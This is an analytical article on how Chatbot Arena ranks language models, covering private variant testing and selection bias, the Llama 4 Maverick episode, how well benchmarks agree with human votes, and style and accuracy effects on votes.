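The calculation places all models on one scale of strength, but there may be no single scale that fits people with different needs. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using an LLM judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on Python game programming but only 53.3% on film recommendations. By the formula above, these results correspond to leads of about 585 and 23 points. With 30 prompts per topic these figures are rough, but the gap is far too wide to be noise. A single score averages over such differences, so it depends on what visitors happen to ask.

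The mix of prompts that visitors submit to Arena changes over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of Arena, found that the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, while English fell from over 80% to nearly half. A model that Arena retired in 2023 was never tested on the newer mix, but its old results still influence the scores of the models it met. The study also simulated four models as the prompts shifted gradually from one kind of task to another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the final order of the models, because D's losses stayed in the record without the wins it would have gained later.

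Chiang and colleagues expected their visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. They warned that prompts from a chat website may not reflect how models are used in companies or specialised fields. A bank whose customers ask about blocked cards therefore cannot assume that Arena's ranking holds for its assistant.

The usual standard errors also assume that votes are independent. Fifty votes from one person who always prefers the longer answer contain less information than one vote each from fifty people. In the data from January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. Repeat voting was therefore probably not a serious problem then, although a few people may have voted much more often.

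Collecting more votes does not correct a mistake that most voters make. To check for such mistakes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to rejudge 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, spending three to five minutes on each to look up the facts. Visitors had given GPT-4 Turbo 81.2% of the wins, while the two expert graders gave it 86.9% and 89.4%. Taken at face value, the experts' verdicts mean that GPT-4 Turbo leads by 330 to 370 points instead of 254. The researchers attribute most of the difference between visitors and experts to visitors overlooking factual errors. Visitors still agreed with each expert on more than 70% of the battles, while the experts agreed with each other on 89.8%. Presentation also influences votes, and Arena adjusts its scores for style features such as length.

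### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, a model from Meta ranked near the top of Arena under the name Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. This version differed from the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had just released for anyone to download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to suit human preferences. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the released version to the site and promised to change its rules.

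The released version of Llama 4 Maverick did much worse, ranking 260th of 427 in November 2026. Newer models explain part of its low rank, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 Preview, which date from about the same time, still ranked 95th and 96th, and a version of GPT-4o from May 2024 ranked 236th. A company that chose Llama 4 Maverick because of its rank in early April would have received a model that did not have that rank.

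### The best of 27 variants

The episode drew attention to Arena's practice of letting developers test unreleased models under code names. Singh and colleagues collected anonymous battles between January and March 2025 and counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had 43 if the separate leaderboard for images is included. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles.

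Choosing the best of several variants raises the published score even if all of them are equally good. Every measured score contains some error, and the highest score probably belongs to a variant whose error was positive. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected maximum depends only on the number of variants:

| Equally good variants | Expected error of the best, in standard errors | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
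|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants is therefore rated about two standard errors too high. On the November 2026 leaderboard, an extra 22 points would be enough to move a model from a tie for fifth place into first.

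Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site, submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Chance could easily explain the difference, since the scores had intervals of about 21 points either way. But a developer who published only the higher score would still have benefited from that chance.

Private testing also gives developers data. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the battles, whereas no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3%. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt the model receives. Those prompts are useful because some recur; 7.3% of the prompts from December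 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the version with 30% Arena data in its training mix won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a test made up of exam questions, did not improve. They were 66.5% with no Arena data, 64.4% with 30%, and 65.9% with 70%.

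### Arena's reply

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the organisers accepted some of the recommendations and rejected most of the criticism. The main points were these:

| Singh and colleagues | LMArena | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few favoured companies could test many variants in private | The policy has been public since March 2024, and any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows | Whether developers in practice had equal access |
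| Choosing the best variant inflates scores considerably | The gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it disappears as new votes arrive | How much variants differ, and whether choosing among them is a fault |
| Identical copies received different scores | Their intervals overlap | Little: both accounts fit ordinary sampling error |
| Open models receive a small share of the data | Open models account for 40.9% | Mainly what counts as "open" |
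| Leading companies' models appear far more often | Arena shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users | Whether that is a good enough reason |
| Arena data can raise performance by 112% | Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, so the result does not apply to Arena | How large the effect would be with human votes |
| Arena retired 205 models without saying so | It will mark retired models clearly | Little |

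The disagreement about open models is smaller than it looks because the 8.8% figure that LMArena disputes covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues estimate 8.9% for these and 29.7% for models with downloadable weights but more restrictive terms. The total of 38.6% is close to LMArena's 40.9%.

The objection to the 112% figure is partly fair. The figure is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, and an LLM judge decided the comparisons, which were always against the same model. However, Singh and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings, so the training would probably have some effect on human votes.

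The argument about selection is harder to settle. The paper gives its simulation result as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. In its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose, and that this choice determines the result. The current version of the paper describes simulated battles and a Bradley–Terry fit, so part of the objection may concern an earlier version. The two sides hardly need to disagree about the effect of luck alone, since the table above gives 14 points for 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, close to LMArena's 11.

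New votes shrink that error because they were not used to choose the variant. If a variant enters the leaderboard 22 points too high after 1,000 votes and then collects 2,000 more, the error falls to about 7 points.

If one of the 27 variants truly suits Arena's visitors better, its high score will last. *Feedback on Figure 7* regards this as the benchmark working as intended, and The Decoder reports that the organisers similarly defend helping developers satisfy millions of people's preferences as a good thing. That seems right if the purpose is to find out what Arena's visitors like. It is less convincing if readers take the rank as a sign of general quality, since a developer with 27 attempts can choose the variant that best fits this audience, while a developer with one attempt cannot.

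When Arena first replied to criticism, it stressed that it publishes only the released model's score. Willison argues in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that this lets developers hide weaker scores. He would like a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer tested and their scores.

### What has changed since

Private testing was already common by then. In 2025, LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside about 400 public models. In its reply, LMArena promised to mark models as "provisional" if their makers had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to keep the mark until 2,000 new votes had come in. Under the broader but vaguer rule that followed in September 2025, any model that was tested anonymously carries the label "preliminary" until it has "enough" new votes.

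Arena's rules also address the kind of problem seen with Llama 4. A developer that wants a score at launch, before general release, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of April, let developers choose the written instructions that a public model received during testing. The current version does not mention this option.

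Arena has clearly made one of the five changes that Singh and colleagues called for, by publishing a list of retired models. It has not adopted a fixed limit on private variants or a requirement to publish every score. Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before testing is complete. The policy also does not require Arena to remove equal shares of open and proprietary models. The "typically uniform" draw only partly meets the call for a change in sampling, because Arena can still adjust it.

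In July 2026, Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval, which supplies automatic ratings while a new model waits for human votes, so a model's early score may not be based on any human votes.

Arena has become a business whose customers include the companies it ranks. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported in June that Arena's paid evaluations were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. This makes outside checks more important, though it is not evidence of favouritism. Arena says anyone can audit the leaderboard because the ranking code is public, but it releases only a fraction of the votes. Outsiders can therefore test the method but cannot recalculate the full ranking.

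## How closely benchmark scores and human preferences agree across models

Benchmark scores cost much less to collect than human ratings, so it would be convenient if they predicted how much people will like a model. Published correlations between the two range from below 0.5 to 0.99. The choice of models explains much of that range, so a correlation is hard to interpret without knowing which models it covers.

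### The Llama 2 study

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) tested the four chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, which have 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters but otherwise differ little. They scored each version on 160 benchmarks, counting each subject within large tests such as MMLU as a separate benchmark.

They also paid 2,104 people to compare each version's answers with those of GPT-3.5. The comparisons covered 11,291 answers to single requests, such as how to make minestrone soup or how to reword a complaint about parking more politely, and 2,081 conversations of 3 to 15 turns. At least three people rated each comparison on a scale from 1, a strong preference for Llama 2, to 7, a strong preference for GPT-3.5. The researchers averaged the ratings by type of request, which gave each model 55 human scores, and then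 correlated every benchmark with every human score, for a total of 8,800 correlations.

Most of these correlations were strongly positive. Some of the best predictors were ARC's science questions, MMLU's questions on nutrition and human ageing, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking for the most plausible continuation of a text. People tended to prefer the versions of Llama 2 that did well on such tests, even though they rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions.

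Ratings for language assistance and open question answering were exceptions, with almost no correlation with most benchmarks. The result for open question answering surprised the researchers because their benchmarks included tests of question answering. Ratings for safety, and for requests designed to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, correlated negatively with most benchmarks, so the versions with better scores tended to do worse against GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that safety benchmarks may be poor. If the pattern holds more widely, a bank that picks the model with the best benchmark scores could get one that handles a fraudster's questions worse.

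Schaeffer and colleagues then tried to predict the human ratings from about 150 benchmark scores. They fitted a linear formula to three of the four models and used it to predict the ratings of the fourth. They repeated this, leaving out each model in turn, and most predictions were close to the actual ratings.

### What four models can establish

The large number of raters makes each model's human score fairly precise. But a correlation across models has only as many data points as there are models, which in this case is four. A standard approximation for its uncertainty converts r to

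z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. A correlation of 0.90 gives z = 1.47, with a standard error of 1 for four models. Converted back, the 95% interval runs from −0.45 to almost 1.00. More raters would not narrow it, but more models would: with 20 models, the interval would run from 0.76 to 0.96.

High correlations are also common by chance when there are only four models. If two scores are unrelated and normally distributed, every value of r from −1 to 1 is equally likely. About 5% of correlations would then exceed 0.90, or 440 out of 8,800. A list of the benchmarks that best predict human ratings will therefore include some chance results, so the success of the nutrition questions is weak evidence that they predict human ratings.

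Model size probably explains why most of the correlations were positive, which luck does not. The four models differ mainly in their number of parameters, and larger models are usually better at most things. Any two scores that rise with size will correlate, even if they have nothing else in common. Disk space, for example, would rank the four models perfectly on any test where the larger model always beats the smaller one, but it would be little help in predicting which of two 70-billion-parameter models people will prefer.

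Size could also explain the successful predictions. If ratings rise smoothly with size, the 34-billion-parameter model's rating must fall between those of the next smaller and larger models, and a formula could place it there from size alone. The researchers warn against reading too much into predictions from so few models. A more demanding test would use models of similar size from different companies, since buyers usually choose between those.

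The researchers also looked for structure in the 8,800 correlations by arranging them in a table with 160 rows and 55 columns and applying a *singular value decomposition*, which breaks a table into a sum of simple patterns. The number of nonzero singular values is the number of patterns required. The researchers found three patterns and interpreted the strongest as general ability and the others as properties such as safety and dependence on context.

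However, with four models there cannot be more than three. To calculate a Pearson correlation, one subtracts the mean from each test's four scores. The four differences add up to zero, so the fourth follows from the other three. If A holds these differences for the benchmarks and B holds them for the human scores, each row rescaled to the same length, the table of correlations is

C = AB^T, with rank(C) ≤ 3.

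The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The paper's appendix gives the maximum as four, but subtracting the mean reduces it to three. Spearman's correlation has the same limit because it is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. Kendall's τ compares models in pairs, and four models form six pairs, so its limit is six. With τ, the researchers found four patterns in the same data. The number three therefore comes from the study's design and is not evidence that human preference has three dimensions. The relative strength of the patterns mainly indicates that one ordering of the four models fits most of the tests.

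### Why agreement weakens among similar models

Even a correlation based on many models can mislead a buyer who is choosing between a few good ones. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.90 with Arena's scores across a wide range of models, and the Arena scores have a standard deviation of 40 points. Differences on the benchmark account for a spread of 0.90 × 40 = 36 points, and everything else that influences votes accounts for √(1 − 0.90²) × 40, or about 17 points.

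Now suppose the buyer considers only strong models, whose benchmark scores are a third as spread out. The benchmark accounts for a spread of only 12 points among these models, while everything else still accounts for 17. The total spread is √(12² + 17.4²) = 21.2 points, and the correlation falls to 12/21.2, or 0.57. Statisticians call this effect *range restriction*. If r is the correlation over the wide range and u is the ratio of the narrow standard deviation to the wide one, the new correlation is

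r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

| Correlation over the wide range | Half the spread | A third | A fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The formula assumes a linear relationship and that other influences on votes are equally strong at the top and bottom of the range. Either assumption may be wrong. For instance, if the best models have nearly solved a benchmark, the remaining differences between their scores may be mostly noise, which would lower the correlation further.

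Agreement can be high across all models but low among the leaders. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in results from more than 50 benchmarks, including Arena. Agreement was lower among models with neighbouring ranks than among randomly chosen ones, and the benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three models. Kendall's τ between Arena and MT-Bench, a set of questions graded by an LLM judge, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models chosen. At 0.65, the two benchmarks rank about 82% of pairs of models in the same order, and at 0.99, nearly all of them. The researchers recommend using at least ten models, sampling them at random from the full range, and reporting the agreement within groups of neighbouring models.

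A correlation based on only a few models can be too high as well as too low. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) searched for the best single predictor of each of 133 benchmarks. It warns that some very high correlations between unrelated types of benchmark come from just five leading models, and it attributes them to the choice of models. Searching for the highest correlation makes such matches likely, because with five models about one unrelated benchmark in 75 would have a correlation beyond ±0.95 by chance, and there were more than 100 candidates.

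### Benchmarks built to predict votes

In 2024, several groups built benchmarks meant to reproduce Arena's ranking without waiting for votes. In Arena-Hard, an LLM judge compares each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of one fixed model, the *anchor*. AlpacaEval does the same with 805 instructions, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. WildBench takes its tasks from real chatbot conversations and gives the judge a checklist for each one. MixEval selects questions with known answers from older benchmarks so that the mix resembles what people ask online.

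Benchmark makers advertised very high correlations with Arena: 0.96 for MixEval, 0.98 for WildBench and length-controlled AlpacaEval, and 98.6% for Arena-Hard. These figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and different correlation coefficients. Perlitz and colleagues found a Kendall's τ of 0.82 between AlpacaEval and Arena, but τ is usually lower than the other coefficients for the same data. If both scores are normally distributed, the Pearson correlation equals sin(πτ/2), so a τ of 0.82 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.96.

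Benchmarks with known answers agreed less closely with human preferences. *LiveBench* (2024), which scores answers against verified solutions, generally followed the same trends as Arena and Arena-Hard, but some models did noticeably better or worse on it than on the other two.

Arena-Hard's close match with Arena did not hold for later models. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested the benchmark's second version, which adds 250 creative-writing prompts. They ran it on 22 models, including o3, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, using each model in turn as the anchor and comparing the resulting rankings with Arena's. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average τ was 0.48, which means the benchmark put about 74% of the pairs in the same order as Arena's voters. By the formula above, this corresponds to a Pearson correlation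 of about 0.68, which is much too far below 98.6% for the choice of coefficient to explain the difference.

Agreement with Arena depended partly on the anchor. It was lowest with o3 (τ = 0.32) and highest with the weaker Qwen3 32B (τ = 0.58). The judge preferred o3's answer to every other model's on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts provide little information about which of the other models is better. A middling anchor wins some comparisons and loses others, so it separates the models more effectively.

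Most of the disagreement with Arena probably has causes other than the anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had the judge compare every model with every other, and the rankings based on a single anchor matched the full ranking with an average τ of 0.90. The judge may prefer different answers than Arena's visitors do, and the benchmark's prompts are harder than the usual mix on the site. The models may also have been closer in strength than those of 2024.

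Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are too few to separate models of similar quality. If one model is better than another on 55% of the prompts where their results against the anchor differ, the researchers calculate that detecting that advantage would take between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts, depending on the anchor. A developer could still use Arena-Hard to check that a new model is clearly better than the last one, but it is much less suitable for predicting the order of the top models on Arena.

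### Leading models in 2026

Several papers compare human votes with a composite index, usually as a check on something else. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how outdated the models in academic studies are, compares the Epoch Capabilities Index with Arena's scores. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of the choices models make, compares the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with six other measures, including Arena. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses Compar:IA, a French website that collects votes in a similar way to Arena.

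The most recent data come from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well models work in teams. It lists the Intelligence Index (version 4.3.2) and the style-adjusted Arena score for 17 models, most of them released in September or October 2026. The last row of the table is calculated from that list.

| Source | Index | Votes | Models | Spearman's ρ |
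|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Lag* | Epoch Capabilities Index | Arena | 53 | 0.92 |
| *AI Revealed Preferences* | Intelligence Index | Arena | 20 | 0.75 |
| *What Wins a Vote?* | Epoch Capabilities Index | Compar:IA | 38 | 0.72 |
| Wu and colleagues | Intelligence Index | Arena, adjusted for style | 17 | 0.69 |

The highest correlation comes from the largest group of models, which probably also covers the widest range of ability. Adjusting the French votes for formatting did not bring them closer to the index. The correlation was 0.70 with the adjustment and 0.72 without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

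The correlation of about 0.7 between human votes and a composite index is about as strong as the typical correlation between two benchmarks. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares 17 benchmarks with one another and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

An average of many tests contains less noise than a single test, so it should agree better with other measures. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, the Intelligence Index had a correlation of 0.97 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, though this is slightly inflated because the index itself includes science tests. Arena, which is based on people's votes, had the lowest correlation with the index of all six measures, including the model's release date. As with model size in the Llama 2 study,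 general progress over time can create substantial agreement between scores that otherwise have little in common.

For the leading models, the agreement nearly disappears. These are the six models with the highest Intelligence Index in the data from Wu and colleagues:

| Model | Intelligence Index | Rank | Arena score | Rank | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.6 | 1 | 1,509 | 2 | −1 |
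| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56.0 | 2 | 1,478 | 5 | −3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.4 | 3 | 1,503 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.7 | 4 | 1,476 | 6 | −2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.6 | 5 | 1,517 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.8 | 6 | 1,480 | 4 | 2 |

The squared differences add up to 34, so ρ = 1 − 204/210 = 0.03. Other subsets of the 17 models show how much the overall figure owes to the weaker ones:

| Models included | Number | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ |
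|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| All except the two lowest on the index | 15 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Seventh to fifteenth on the index | 9 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Six highest on the index | 6 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Range restriction accounts for most of this decline. The index has a standard deviation of 11.9 points over all 17 models and 2.3 points among the top six, which makes u about 0.19. Starting from a correlation of 0.82, the formula predicts 0.27 for the top six, not far from the actual 0.19. The top models' index scores are so similar that other influences on the votes outweigh the differences between them, so the decline need not reflect a special conflict between votes and benchmarks at the top.

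Six models is also a very small sample, so ρ would have to reach 0.89 to be statistically significant. The result depends heavily on the benchmark too. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, has a rank correlation with Arena of 0.66 for the same six models and 0.80 for all 17. Perhaps the exam has more in common with what Arena's visitors value than the index does, since the index also covers long tasks that models carry out on their own. But with so few models, the difference between the index's 0.03 and the exam's 0.66 could also be due to chance.

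Random error in the votes is too small to explain why some models rank so differently on the two lists. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra are practically level on the index, but Argon leads by 41 points on Arena, which means voters would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. With only 5,000 votes, a model's 95% interval would be about ±10 points. Either Argon's answers appeal to visitors in some way that the index does not measure, or the two lists are based on somewhat different setups. The index figures are for each model's highest reasoning setting, which Arena's visitors may not have used.

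The differences are larger further down the list. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 15 points lower than Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the index but 18 points higher on Arena. Both Google models and all four Chinese models rank higher with voters than on the index, while Grok 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each rank six places lower with voters.

For a buyer, a correlation may be less useful than knowing how often a lead on the index goes with a lead on Arena. The 17 models form 136 pairs:

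| Difference on the Intelligence Index | Pairs | Same order on Arena | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 points | 34 | 18 | 53% |
| 5 to less than 10 points | 32 | 21 | 66% |
| 10 points or more | 70 | 62 | 89% |

A lead of less than 5 points on the index therefore predicts which model has the higher Arena score barely better than chance, while a lead of 10 points or more predicts it fairly reliably. Because each model appears in 16 of the 136 pairs, the percentages are less certain than they would be if the pairs were independent. They also apply only to one version of the index and one group of models.

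Arena's overall ranking also averages over topics. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted by topic the prompts behind 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI, and the order of the 53 models changed from topic to topic. A benchmark could therefore match the overall ranking well but predict preferences on one topic badly, or the reverse.

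## What people reward when they choose between two answers

A visitor to Arena may choose an answer because it is correct, thorough or well organised in appearance, and the vote does not record which. A benchmark that checks only correctness will therefore rank answers differently from voters whenever they choose an attractive answer over a more accurate one. Several analyses estimate how much each quality affects votes. Accuracy has the largest effect overall, but a small error loses an answer few votes, and greater length can make up for them.

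### Adjusting scores for style

*Style features* are measurable properties of an answer's presentation, such as its length, lists, tables and tone. Arena's default ranking has adjusted for some of them since May 2025 (Huang, Wang and colleagues, *RSI Arena*, 2026). The method, called style control, dates from a 2024 blog post by LMSYS, the research group that started Arena. *Does style matter? Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) motivates the method with two imaginary models, one that gives correct but terse answers and one that gives weaker answers that are long and nicely formatted. The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives each model a single score that combines substance and style.

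Style control adds the differences in style to the fit. For each battle, Arena measures the length of both answers in tokens, the pieces in which a model processes text, and counts their headers, lists and bold passages. A difference of 20 tokens hardly matters between two long answers but matters a lot between two short ones, so each difference is relative to the total:

z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B).

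Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give z = 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give z = 0.33. After rescaling, so that z = 1 means one standard deviation, the chance of a win becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)),

where β is a model's strength and each γ is the weight of one style feature. The fit estimates all of them together. It can separate them because the same model writes more in some battles than in others. If model A tends to win more often when it happens to write more, length receives a positive weight, and A's strength no longer includes the votes that its usual length would earn.

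Huang and colleagues list the weights that Arena published in 2024 next to those from their own two rounds of voting:

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Arena's weight for length gives an answer one standard deviation longer 1.28 times the odds of winning. Between equally strong models, the longer answer would win 56% of the time. This advantage equals about 43 points on Arena's scale, more than the 34 points between first and fifteenth place in November 2026.

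The weights for the other features vary a lot between the three columns. The two rounds of RSI Arena had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes, so their estimates are imprecise. Long answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text, so it is hard to tell which of these features voters are responding to. The combined effect of style is easier to estimate than that of any one feature.

The adjustment can change a ranking considerably. In 2024, it moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In the first round of RSI Arena, where the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, NVIDIA's own chat model led the best competitor by 21 points without the adjustment and by one point with it. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an experimental version that also includes the number of emojis and how positive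 or negative an answer sounds.

### Why the adjustment does not show that style is worthless

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant why a card payment failed. One reply gives the reason, and a longer one also lists the steps for making the payment go through. Some customers may choose the longer reply because they want the extra help, and others because they like the look of a list. Style control cannot distinguish between these customers, so it would attribute part of the preference to length and lists even when customers wanted the help.

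*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the adjusted score as showing what people would prefer if every model had the same style. This is useful to know, but it is different from knowing which model gives better answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. For example, working through a reasoning problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better, and votes collected in the ordinary way cannot separate the two effects.

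In the second round of RSI Arena, one competitor's typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and its deficit against NVIDIA's model shrank from 207 points to 35, even after the adjustment for style. The fuller answers may have been better. The adjustment, which assumes a simple relationship between style and votes, may also have failed to remove all of the effect of such a large change.

The estimated link between a style feature and winning depends on which other features are in the formula. *What Wins a Vote?* analyzes French votes from the Compar:IA website. When bold text was the only style feature included, one standard deviation more of it was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% with the other formatting features included, and to 11% with length and several measures of language added. In this fullest version, more varied vocabulary was still associated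 with 17% higher odds. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks.

Some models moved even further on Compar:IA's live leaderboard, which has its own version of style control. In July 2026, the adjustment raised GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and lowered Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Many readers would find the adjusted order more plausible, but mainly because they already expect GPT-5.3 to be the better model.

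Adjusting for formatting did not bring the ranking closer to benchmarks, as would be expected if the adjustment mostly removed a bias. It slightly lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks in the comparison, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, but each change was small enough to be chance. The fullest adjustment lowered six of the seven correlations. These tests are not decisive, since the Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest of the seven, did not cover either of the two models whose positions changed so much on the live leaderboard.

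Bold text was also less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations. Its use was linked to 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, and 7% higher odds when they voted after several. Formatting may make a good first impression that fades as the conversation continues. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or tastes, which could also explain the difference. A proper test would show people the same content in randomly chosen formats.

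Until someone runs such tests on a large scale, both rankings are useful. A company that will use a model with its default style should probably pay more attention to the unadjusted votes, because its customers will see that style. A company that plans to specify length and format has more reason to look at the adjusted votes, although these do not measure how well a model follows such instructions.

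### How voters trade accuracy against length

Style control compares models without measuring whether their answers are correct. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) added a measure of accuracy in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They had an LLM judge, GLM 5.2, grade the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10 in 128,317 English-language battles between 105 models, from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025.

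Their model assigns each answer a *utility*, a number for how attractive it is to a voter. In simplified form,

V = (style features × their weights) + model effect − w × L(s).

L(s) is the penalty for an accuracy score of s instead of 10, and w is how much the voter cares about accuracy, with an average of 1. The model effect covers whatever else people like or dislike about a model's answers. If the voter does not reject both answers, the chance of choosing A is

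P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)).

Voters punish serious errors much more than small ones. A score of 7 lowers an answer's utility by 0.29, so a perfect answer beats an otherwise identical one scored 7 only 57% of the time. A score of 3 lowers utility by 1.3, which is 1.01 more than a score of 7 does, so an answer scored 7 wins 73% of the time against one scored 3.

An answer one standard deviation longer than the other gains 0.39, so it wins 60% of the time if all else is equal. The researchers measure length on a logarithmic scale, so a standard deviation is a ratio, not a fixed number of words. The shortest tenth of answers had at most 81 tokens and the longest tenth at least 1,700. If the logarithms are roughly normally distributed, one standard deviation longer means about 3.3 times as long.

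Now let a perfect answer compete with a longer one scored 7. The longer answer gains 0.39 for length and loses 0.29 for accuracy. Its net advantage is 0.10, so it wins about 52% of the time. The same calculation for other scores gives:

| Accuracy of the weaker answer | Penalty | Perfect answer wins, same length | Perfect answer wins, weaker answer 3.3 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 53% | 44% |
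| 7 | 0.29 | 57% | 48% |
| 6 | 0.41 | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 62% | 53% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 79% | 71% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 95% | 92% |

Tripling an answer's length therefore makes up for a drop in accuracy from 10 to about 6, but falls far short of making up for a drop to 3. These figures apply to a voter with average tastes and an average prompt. Accuracy mattered less for prompts whose winning answers are long and heavily formatted. For a prompt one standard deviation further in that direction, a perfect answer's share against one scored 7 fell from 57% to 54%.

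Voters may not notice a small error, so choosing an answer that contains one doesn't mean they knowingly preferred it to a correct answer. A longer answer may also contain useful information that the short one lacks. The judge was instructed to ignore helpfulness, so it gave a bare "3" a perfect score when someone asked for the cube root of 27. Voters therefore probably prefer longer answers partly because they are more complete.

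The same analysis helps explain why benchmark scores predict votes. Without accuracy or style in the analysis, a model with ten more points on an early version of the Intelligence Index would be expected to win 56% of the time. With both included, the same lead predicted a win rate of only 53%. Roughly half of high-scoring models' advantage thus seems to come from answers that are more accurate or better presented.

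### How far to trust the accuracy grades

The accuracy scores come from a language model, which can be wrong, so Fradkin and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, grade both answers in 1,400 battles. They sorted the scores into low (0 to 3), middle (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). The two judges put an answer in the same group 81% of the time, but most of that agreement was on clearly good answers. The second judge confirmed 91% of the high grades but only 46% of the middle ones.

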